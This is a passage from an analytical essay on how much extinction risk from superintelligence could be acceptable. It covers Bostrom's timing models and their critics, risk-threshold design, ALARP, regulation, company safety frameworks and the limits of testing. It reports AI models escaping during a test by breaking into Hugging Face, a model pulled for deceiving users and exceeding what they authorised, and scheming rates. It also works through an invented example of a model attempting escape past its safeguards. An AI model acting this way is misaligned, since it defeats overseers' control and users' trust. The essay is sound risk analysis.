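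Most people also value the next ten years of life more than ten years in the distant future. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Bostrom allows for this in some of his models by using a risk aversion of 0.26 over years of life, a typical figure from health economics. Someone with this level of risk aversion would want about a 60% chance of success before risking death for a doubled lifespan. But when the choice is between exactly 40 years of life and a gamble on exactly 1,400, it only lowers the highest acceptable risk of death from 97% to 93%, because the gain is so large.

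A critic could object that the 0.26 figure comes from health economists' studies of choices between lifespans people can imagine, and nobody has experience of choosing between 40 years and 1,400. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life, which would greatly reduce the acceptable risk. He rejects this view, arguing that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

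### When to launch

So far the choice has been between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safer methods. Suppose the chance of extinction at launch starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be today's death rate, which he sets at 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if people launch after

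t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if this is zero or less. The table applies the formula to a risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest delays come when research makes moderate progress. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and with hardly any progress, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

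If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when it reaches 19%, however high it was at the start. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of the people now alive would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. Those deaths roughly cancel out the reduction in risk, so there is no further gain from waiting. Discounting the future by 3% a year gives distant benefits less weight, and the best time to launch becomes 11 years, at a risk of 15%.

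Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the real system and use it in the research. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, developers should decide in advance which results would make them wait, rather than set a launch date.

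This plan assumes that developers can build the system without putting people in danger. A much more capable system might escape while its developers were still studying it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face, and the pause would then come too late. The plan also assumes that a company with a working system and competitors close behind would be willing to stop.

### What the 97% leaves out

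Bostrom's 97% figure means only that average life expectancy would be higher if people took a risk that large. He does not claim that the risk is acceptable, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that finding the best overall timing would require considering other important factors.

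Critics doubt that readers will remember these qualifications. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one predicts that people will quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI. The reply is that the person-affecting view is worth studying even if it is not correct, since it may be part of a more plausible view.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks Bostrom cannot avoid responsibility in this way, because he chose to publish the analysis that favours speed and left the other analysis for later. He objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today and largely ignores what they want apart from their own well-being. Many people want humanity to continue after their death. Häggström expects that an average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030.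 He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about asking for people's consent.

Häggström did not survey anyone, so his guess about the average person is weak evidence. But Adrian Kent's test for collider risks raises a similar problem. Kent asked whether people would accept the expected number of deaths if those deaths were certain. Bostrom notes that the chance of doom in his model can also stand for the share of the population that dies. Suppose, then, that a launch would certainly kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years. The average is 56 years per person, more than 40, so the formula favours the launch.

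Almost everyone would call that an atrocity. Yet it would leave about 330 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, while a 96% chance of extinction would most likely leave nobody. Killing people deliberately may be worse than exposing everyone to the same risk, but that is a moral reason the formula doesn't contain. Once we admit such reasons, a higher life expectancy is no longer enough to justify the risk.

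### The false choice between now and never

The 97% limit compares launching immediately with never launching, but hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. If someone could launch today at a 90% risk or in 20 years at a 5% risk, the fact that 90% is below the limit would be no reason to launch today. Bostrom's timing model partly answers this objection because it compares different launch dates.

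The timing model still assumes that ordinary medicine makes no progress while people wait. If medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, gave people an average of 100 more years of life instead of 40, they would lose less by waiting. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they should then wait 17 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of 8% instead of 19%. Bostrom himself describes a case in which research is about to slow ageing by 90%. People would then lose no more from a 50-year delay than they now lose from one of less than ten years.

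The model can also produce strange results when safety research fails. If the risk is 95% and nothing reduces it, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once, since people gain nothing by waiting. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years gives a longer life expectancy than the certainty of living about 40. A society in that position could instead put its effort into medicine, or into a different approach to AI that might be safer.

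### Dangers of not building AI

Waiting has other dangers besides deaths from illness and old age. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone before superintelligence arrives, and an aligned superintelligence might have helped to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this justifies accepting much risk from AI. They estimate that natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years on average, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 or 100. They think AI without assured alignment is likely to shorten it to decades. They add that AI might make the other dangers worse, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

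Bostrom lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or continue in secret. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance very suddenly once it ended. And if governments paused too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A pause might also become permanent, or require a worldwide system of control that someone could later abuse.

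Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. They are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that going ahead would be safer. He prefers that the leading developer use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He concedes that the lead is currently only a few months. In the example above, the best delay was more than nine years, so this kind of pause would be far too short.

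### Counting future people

Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) came to almost the opposite conclusion. It considers the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread through space. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, whereas each year of delay in developing the technology would prevent only some. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom's 2026 paper summarises the result as showing that even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

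Kent puts the number of people who might still live on Earth at 10^17. One per cent of that is 10^15, about 120,000 times the number of people alive today. If all those lives count equally, then, contrary to the person-affecting view, it is worth letting everyone now alive die of old age to raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Many people would find that hard to accept, as they would a 97% risk of extinction. A moderate view would give weight to both present and future people, but there is no formula for how much weight each should get.

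Counting future people does not mean waiting for ever, because other dangers might end humanity first. Bostrom describes a simple timing model by Binder (2021) that weighs the two. Suppose other causes bring a chance h of extinction each year, and the chance of extinction at launch after t years is p(t). The chance that humanity gets through both is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than h, the yearly risk from other dangers. For example, if another year of research would raise that chance from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of about 1.1%, people should wait unless h is more than about 1.1%.

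The deaths of individuals do not appear in this formula, because new people replace those who die. If the risk at launch falls at rate r, the best time to launch is when it reaches h/(h + r), where h is the annual risk of extinction from causes other than AI. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's estimates, which imply that these other causes carry a risk of about 7% by 2100, or just under 0.1% a year. If h is 0.1%, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait 38 years and launch at a risk of about 0.9%. If h is 0.01%, it should wait about 60 years and launch at about 0.1%. From the same starting point, Bostrom's formula for people alive today gave a wait of nine years and a launch risk of 19%.

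Jones finds a similar contrast. If AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less, because they have an endless future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, he finds that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%. This result, which seems to contradict "Astronomical Waste", depends on how many people are born. In Jones's example, each person has as many children per year as before, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever.

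He also tries assuming a fixed number of births, in which case doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive, and the limit is 50%. If the number of people alive stayed the same, one life of 1,400 years would replace twenty lives of 70 years. For someone who counts all lives equally, most of the benefit from longer lives would then disappear, along with the main reason for accepting a large risk.

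### Doubts about the value of the far future

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether the far future is worth as much as "Astronomical Waste" suggests. One of his arguments concerns later risks. Suppose each century has value v and humanity faces the same chance R of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − R) + v(1 − R)² + v(1 − R)³ + … = v(1 − R)/R

If R is 10%, this is nine centuries' worth. If people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the total rises to v/R, or ten centuries' worth. The gain is only one century's worth, whatever R is, because later dangers will probably destroy humanity anyway.

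Survival can be worth billions of years only if the risk of extinction falls to an extremely low level and stays there. People who worry about extinction often expect this. They think humanity is in a short dangerous period, after which better technology or settlements on other planets will make it safe. Thorstad thinks they have not given enough evidence for this. He also warns against assuming that the future population will be as large as possible.

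His argument weakens the claim that almost any delay is worth a tiny reduction in risk, but it gives much less support to taking a large risk now. At a 10% risk per century, extinction today would still lose nine centuries of human life on average, more than ten times as long as anyone now alive can normally expect to live. The argument also weakens the case for optimism about AI. If the risk stays at 10% every century, people who survive the launch of superintelligence are unlikely to enjoy the 1,400 years that Bostrom expects, because humanity would have only about a 23% chance of lasting that long.

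A supporter of superintelligence can reply that it would permanently end the dangerous period, which would make a successful launch extremely valuable. This is a strong reason to build superintelligence eventually but a weak reason to hurry, because the more valuable a successful launch would be, the more important it is to wait while the risk is still falling quickly.

The limits below range from 97% to almost zero. Much of that range comes from disagreement about whose lives count and how much a longer or richer life is worth, and better measurements of AI risk would not resolve that disagreement.

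| Assumptions | Highest risk permitted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count; 1,400 years left instead of 40; now or never | 97% | Bostrom |
| Same, but 60 years left instead of 40 | 33% | Bostrom |
| Same as the first row, but people can wait; risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year | 19%, after 9 years | Bostrom's formula |
| 10% growth; 1% risk a year; logarithmic utility | 33% in total | Jones |
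| 10% growth; 1% risk a year; risk aversion of 2 | 4% in total | Jones |
| 10% growth; 2% risk a year; risk aversion of 1 or more | None | Jones |
| One-off risk; 10% growth; lives twice as long; risk aversion of 2 | 29% | Jones |
| One-off risk; unlimited consumption; no longer lives; risk aversion of 2 | 7% | Jones |
| One-off risk; 30% growth; logarithmic utility | 45% | Growiec and Prettner |
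| One-off risk; 30% growth; risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | Growiec and Prettner |
| One-off risk; 30% growth; risk aversion of 2 | About 0.001% | Growiec and Prettner |
| One-off risk; no longer lives; almost no discounting of the future; risk aversion above 1 | Close to zero | Jones |
| Only humanity's survival counts; other dangers 0.1% a year; AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year | 0.9%, after 38 years | Binder's rule, as Bostrom describes it |

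## How a risk limit for AI would be specified

If governments agreed only that AI may carry a 1 in a million chance of human extinction, developers would not know what they were allowed to do, because the number could apply to each year or to all time, and to one system or to the whole industry. The table shows what five readings of "1 in a million" would permit over a century if five developers each ran four systems.

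| What may carry a 1 in a million chance | Chance of extinction over a century | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world, once | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| The whole world, each year | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| Each developer, each year | 1 in 2,000 | 4.1 million |
| Each system, each year | 1 in 500 | 16 million |
| Each developer, each year, on top of what its rivals would do anyway | No fixed ceiling | No fixed ceiling |

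### What a limit has to state

A limit has to specify which harms it covers. If it covered only extinction, a system could meet it and still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently taking control from humanity while leaving people alive. A limit that covers more kinds of harm can reasonably be higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) illustrates this with American rocket launches. The FAA used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the sum of the old ones.

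The limit also needs to specify the period over which risk is counted. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but terrorists could take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. A misaligned system might also copy itself to other computers and do nothing for a long time. For extinction, it makes more sense to count all the harm that follows from a decision, whenever it happens.

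Regulators would have to specify which decisions the limit covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A limit that applied only to release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

Under the legal "but for" test, something causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Koessler and colleagues think this test is too broad for AI, since a model contributes slightly to a huge number of events. They suggest a limit could cover only direct effects, such as an attack someone carries out with the model's help. Such a limit would probably exclude a nuclear war caused by two countries racing to build superintelligence.

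Finally, whoever sets the limit has to specify how to treat uncertainty. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a system's risk is 1 in 10 million, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The most likely figure is well below a limit of 1 in a million. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for more serious and less reversible harms, which is a reason to use the average or something stricter for extinction.

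### Dividing a world limit among systems

Aviation engineers divide the risk they allow an aeroplane among its possible failures, and a regulator could divide a world limit among AI systems in the same way. If the limit is 1 in a million a year and five developers each run four systems, an equal split gives each system

1/1,000,000 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20,000,000

a year, or 410 expected deaths. Starting from the looser end of Stuart Russell's range, 1 in 100 million, each system would get 1 in 2 billion.

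Adding up the shares doesn't understate the combined risk from individual systems, even if their failures are connected, because the chance that at least one of twenty events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the total leaves out disasters that no single system would cause, such as one that began with two countries' military systems provoking each other. A regulator that held back half the budget for these would have to cut each system's share to 1 in 40 million.

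It is also unclear what counts as a system. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that companies increasingly update their models without fully retraining them. If the danger comes mainly from each new version, and every developer replaces its four systems twice a year, the risk budget has to cover 40 launches.

A world limit on extinction risk does not rise with the number of AI systems. If a sixth developer arrives with four systems, each system's share of the limit falls to 1 in 24 million, and the five existing developers would have to make their systems safer. Airlines do not face this problem because the FAA limits the risk per flight hour, which allows the number of crashes to grow with traffic.

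An equal split is also wasteful if one system is much more dangerous than the others. Regulators could give most of the risk budget to the few systems that need it, or let developers trade their shares, as factories trade permits to emit carbon. Trading would leave the total allowed risk unchanged, but a rich company could buy the right to impose more risk on everybody else.

### When the danger comes all at once

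A yearly limit works for dangers that recur, but it is ambiguous if the danger lies in switching on the first superintelligence. Suppose the limit is a 1 in a million chance of extinction per year, and this one step carries a 1 in 10,000 chance, with no risk before or after it. The developer could claim to be within the limit by averaging the risk over a century, although the risk in the launch year is 100 times the limit.

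Averaging risk over flight hours makes sense for airliners, because they fly millions of hours with similar risk in each. NASA's limit for astronauts, which applies to a whole mission, is a better model for a single dangerous step. An AI regulator could set one limit for the step to superintelligence and a separate yearly limit for everything else.

The regulator would then have to recognise the step in advance, which is hard when capabilities grow gradually and a model may acquire them during training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a possible marker from OpenAI's safety framework. AI would reach it by speeding up AI research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. But the dangerous step might already have happened by the time anyone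 could confirm this, so a cautious regulator would set the marker earlier.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

No test directly measures how likely a system is to cause extinction. Developers can more easily test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Most of them therefore use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. The EU also places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because they are more likely to be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues think the amount of training computation is useful for deciding which models to examine, but too loosely related to risk to determine whether a model is safe.

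One proposal is to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk of a given harm is acceptable. Analysts then map the ways a model could lead to that harm and estimate the chance of each step. They use these estimates to work out how capable a model can become, with given safeguards, before its risk exceeds the limit. The company then tests its models for that level of capability.

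For example, suppose a model at some level of ability has a 1 in 10 chance of trying to escape human control. Its safeguards fail to stop such an attempt 1 time in 1,000, and a model that escapes has a 1 in 100 chance of managing to kill everyone. These numbers are invented, but they show how the method works:

1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This is 20 times the budget of 1 in 20 million. The developer could improve the safeguards until they fail only 1 time in 20,000, or keep the same safeguards and set the capability threshold where an escaped model's chance of killing everyone reaches 1 in 2,000. The calculation would understate the risk if analysts estimated each step separately, because a model clever enough to kill everyone is probably also better at getting past safeguards.

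Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A risk threshold concerns harm itself, while a capability can turn out to be harmless. A common unit, such as expected deaths, lets companies spend on safety where it does the most good. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for companies to find a risk and then decide it is acceptable. Regulators can let developers find the cheapest way to meet the limit, so the rules do not require specific safety measures that soon become outdated.

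Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To make this harder, they suggest asking different assessors about each step of the estimate, so that none of them knows what total their answer will produce. They also admit that general-purpose models have effects nobody can foresee, and that people disagree about how much weight to give future generations.

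Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now inform decisions but not determine them. A company might leave a capability threshold unchanged even though its risk estimates suggest that the threshold is too loose, because the capability is very useful or the estimates look wrong. This approach is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it loses much of the protection that a firm limit would provide against wishful thinking. Koessler and colleagues even list a rival's upcoming release among the things a company may consider, although a firm limit would matter most when a company faces that kind of pressure.

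Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, later tried to close this gap. They want each company to state the probability and severity of harm it will accept. The company would then set pairs of measurable conditions, so that once a model reaches a certain capability, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. It would also explain why each pair keeps the remaining risk below the stated level. They add that publishing the level lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes it.

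*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI companies' safety levels with the "safety integrity levels" of other industries, which specify how much a safeguard must reduce a risk. In the example above, the model without safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, so its safeguards would need to reduce the risk 20,000-fold. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a new training method cut the rate of scheming at least tenfold, from over 10% to under 1%, though the tests may not resemble the situations that matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists both setting criteria and deciding whether a risk is acceptable as still unsolved.

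### What ALARP would demand

For extinction, the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable would be enormous. Cutting the chance that everyone dies by 1 in a million saves 8,200 lives on average. At £2 million for each prevented death, roughly the figure that British government departments use, the reduction is worth

8,200 × £2,000,000 = £16.4 billion

or £2 for each person alive. That is several hundred times what the whole world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, by the estimate that Growiec and Prettner cite. The gross disproportion test would raise the required spending to £49 billion with a factor of three and £164 billion with a factor of ten. If we valued lives according to average world income instead of British income, the figures would probably be a few times lower, but still huge.

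Developers would still have a duty to reduce risk after meeting the budget. A system with a 1 in 20 million risk of extinction a year causes 410 expected deaths a year, so removing that risk for one year is worth £820 million, at £2 million per death. Regulators would need to set a level of risk below which they stop asking for improvements. HSE's level for an individual, 1 in a million a year, would be far too high, since it would let developers stop reducing risk at 8,200 expected deaths a year.

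Time also counts as a sacrifice in the legal test, so the duty can require delay. If each day of waiting costs a developer £100 million in lost income, a benefit of £16.4 billion justifies waiting 164 days. The justified delay is much shorter if the regulator also counts people who die while waiting for an aligned superintelligence. If superintelligence would have saved all of the roughly 170,000 people who die each day, a 1 in a million reduction in risk justifies a delay of only about 70 minutes, or 12 hours with a factor of ten. A reduction of one percentage point would justify about 16 months even without that factor.

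Britain's nuclear regulator leaves wider national benefits out of its decisions, so it would probably ignore these deaths and require the longer delay. The reviewers who want to reform its rules would presumably count them. For AI, whether to count these deaths matters far more than the exact value placed on a life.

Maritime regulators include benefits in another way, using company revenue to measure them. They took the ratio of risk to revenue in aviation and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues object that the benefit of a scientific advance may never appear in a company's revenue. The method would also let an AI company double the risk it imposes by doubling its sales.

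Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem to be infinite, and so would the risk. They think ALARP eases this difficulty because whoever is responsible for the risk can deploy the system once further improvements would cost grossly more than they are worth.

ALARP works only if the severity of extinction is finite. If extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is worth more than any sum of money, so no cost could be disproportionate. The developer would have to keep spending forever or not build the system at all. Counting extinction as 8.2 billion deaths avoids this problem, but the solution then comes from choosing a finite value, not from ALARP.

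Engineers often meet the ALARP duty by following established good practice, which requires no figure for severity. But Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI has few established standards. A 1% chance of extinction each year is also far above HSE's upper limit, so a developer that expects that much risk could not use ALARP as a defence.

### What regulators require

In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated (quoted in Koessler et al.). Companies may define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, or the safeguards in place, so a company can keep the promise without stating a probability.

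The EU goes further. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Under Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories must define measurable levels of danger, or "tiers", for the main risks, including loss of control. They base the tiers on what a model can do and may add estimates of risk. They must then justify why their use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that people get around.

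Companies that sign may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Before selling it in the EU, they must send the EU's AI Office their reasons and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so with a word such as "moderate". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, includes a recital in which signatories recognise the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment.

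These measures contain no number for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must decide in advance, so they cannot quietly relax the standard just before a release. Two companies that sign the same code could still accept risks that differ by a factor of a thousand.

A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fines may discourage developers from setting precise limits, since a vague commitment is harder to violate.

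The US government finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models by August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the framework was still confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether it sets a risk limit, or whether a tested model met that limit.

### What companies state

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Meta scored highest on stating how much risk it would tolerate, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. None of the 12 companies stated what probability of a given severity of harm it would accept.

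Some AI companies gave numbers for severity. xAI's framework referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its capability levels for that risk exploratory.

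The scores depend on SaferAI's view of what a good framework contains, and they measure what companies wrote in 2025, not what those companies did. But the absence of a stated probability is easy to check and does not depend on the scoring.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" model could create new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. In November 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, it described stricter reviews at each stage of a model's life and said it now uses safety cases. It asks whether the protections together are "sufficient", which still leaves open how much risk may remain.

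A risk limit stated in words can be enough to stop a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi that quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra and gone beyond what they had authorised. Comparing a new model with its predecessor can show that the new one is worse, but it does not show that the predecessor was safe enough.

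Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the company's earlier policy set capability levels, specified the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause if it fell short. The new version relies on a published safety plan and regular risk reports, and provides for outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

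The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They accept that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments. But thezvi thinks admitting this openly was better than silently breaking the commitments later.

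A list on Anthropic's website shows three further revisions by the end of May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. A limit that a company can rewrite four times in five months does not constrain it much, although frequent revisions are reasonable when a technology develops this fast.

Anthropic's reports also rate some risks in words such as "very low" or "low". Readers can use these words to rank models, but not to tell how many deaths the company is prepared to risk. Someone might reasonably describe both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a billion chance as very low. For human extinction, the first means 8.2 million expected deaths and the second means about eight.

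### Whether others would build it anyway

AI companies often compare their risk with what would happen without them. Anthropic wrote in its earlier framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small", and it might require less of itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI may also relax its requirements after a rival's release, provided overall risk does not increase. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

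Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is a sensible measure for some harms. Criminals already break into computers, so a regulator may want to know how many more attacks a new model would cause. Koessler and colleagues recommend this measure for existing dangers of this kind, but distinguish them from new ones, such as an AI system escaping human control, for which there was no risk before AI to compare with.

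Whether it helps a developer to compare the risk with and without its work depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing extinction. Together they create a 4.9% chance, which falls to 3.9% if one of them stops. That developer adds almost as much risk as it would create alone, so the risks from the other four don't excuse its own.

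The argument is stronger if only the first superintelligence matters. Suppose a careful developer would launch with a 5% risk of extinction, and a careless rival would launch a little later with a 10% risk. If the careful developer's success made the rival's system harmless, going first would halve the risk and save 410 million lives on average. Someone who believed this could have a good reason to launch, even though 5% is far above any limit a regulator would set.

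But the rival's 10% risk may not be fixed. The rival may be rushing because the careful developer is close behind. If so, it might take two more years and reduce its risk to 4% if the careful developer withdrew. The careful developer would then be making the world less safe by staying in the race. Koessler and colleagues warn that when developers count their competitors' future systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

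This reasoning can make every developer's marginal risk zero. If each of five developers is certain that another would build the same system with the same 10% risk of extinction, none of them adds risk by going ahead. Yet the world still faces that 10% risk, which would disappear if all five stopped. A limit on marginal risk alone therefore cannot keep the total below any fixed level.

Comparisons with rivals can also loosen standards gradually. If every new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already on the market, the fiftieth could be 107 times as risky as the first. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not increase is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

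A company can still use marginal risk to decide whether stopping alone would help. If it would not, the company has a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals, but that does not make the risk more acceptable. Anthropic's new policy partly reflects this by separating what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should have to do. According to thezvi, the company's risk reports are also supposed to describe the absolute risk even when the marginal risk is small. Thezvi adds that if the rules for everyone are what safety requires, a company that does less is not being safe enough.

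Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. If it gave each member a share of an absolute limit on extinction risk, no member could use another's carelessness to excuse its own. Developers outside the body would still add to the total risk, so members would have to reserve part of the limit for them or accept that the total might exceed it.

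## Whether anyone could show that an AI system meets the limit

Even if the companies agreed on an absolute limit and divided it among themselves, each would still need evidence that its systems stayed within its share. That evidence would have to be extraordinarily strong if the limit were close to a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction a year, the highest risk in Stuart Russell's range.

### How much testing a small number requires

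The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run of that length would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5%, then

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. A tester who wants to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100 million needs 300 million trials without a failure, or about 474 million trials if one of them fails.

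With 1,000 computers, testers could finish 300 million one-second trials in three and a half days. Testing takes far longer when each trial lasts hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a computer that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion 10-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

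Fixing faults as they appear is not enough, because programmers find the common faults first and the rare ones can take centuries to appear. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six fixes. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach aviation's figure, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

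Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Someone who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To give it an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours first. Any further confidence has to come from what they knew before the test. A tester who sees a program run for 1,000 hours and then claims it will run for a million must have more or less believed that before the test.

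A good record with similar products adds little. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we start out knowing nothing about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that had released 20 AI models without a catastrophe, the chance of one with the next model would be 1 in 22, or almost 5%. This isn't a realistic estimate, because we do know something about AI models, but it shows that a short record can't establish that a risk is very small.

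Littlewood and Strigini note that aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour excludes software faults, so regulators can still certify airliners full of software. The standard for aircraft software, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from features of the code, because its drafters did not trust the results of the available methods. Manufacturers instead rely on a disciplined development process. Keeping designs simple and changing trusted ones in small steps also helps. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that engineers can calculate reliability accurately only if few components interact. Once aircraft are in service, millions of flights provide evidence that laboratory tests could not.

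AI developers can copy very little of this. Training does not produce code that a reviewer can read, each generation of models differs a lot from the last, and billions of components interact. Evidence from use would come too late to prevent extinction.

### Why AI systems are harder to test

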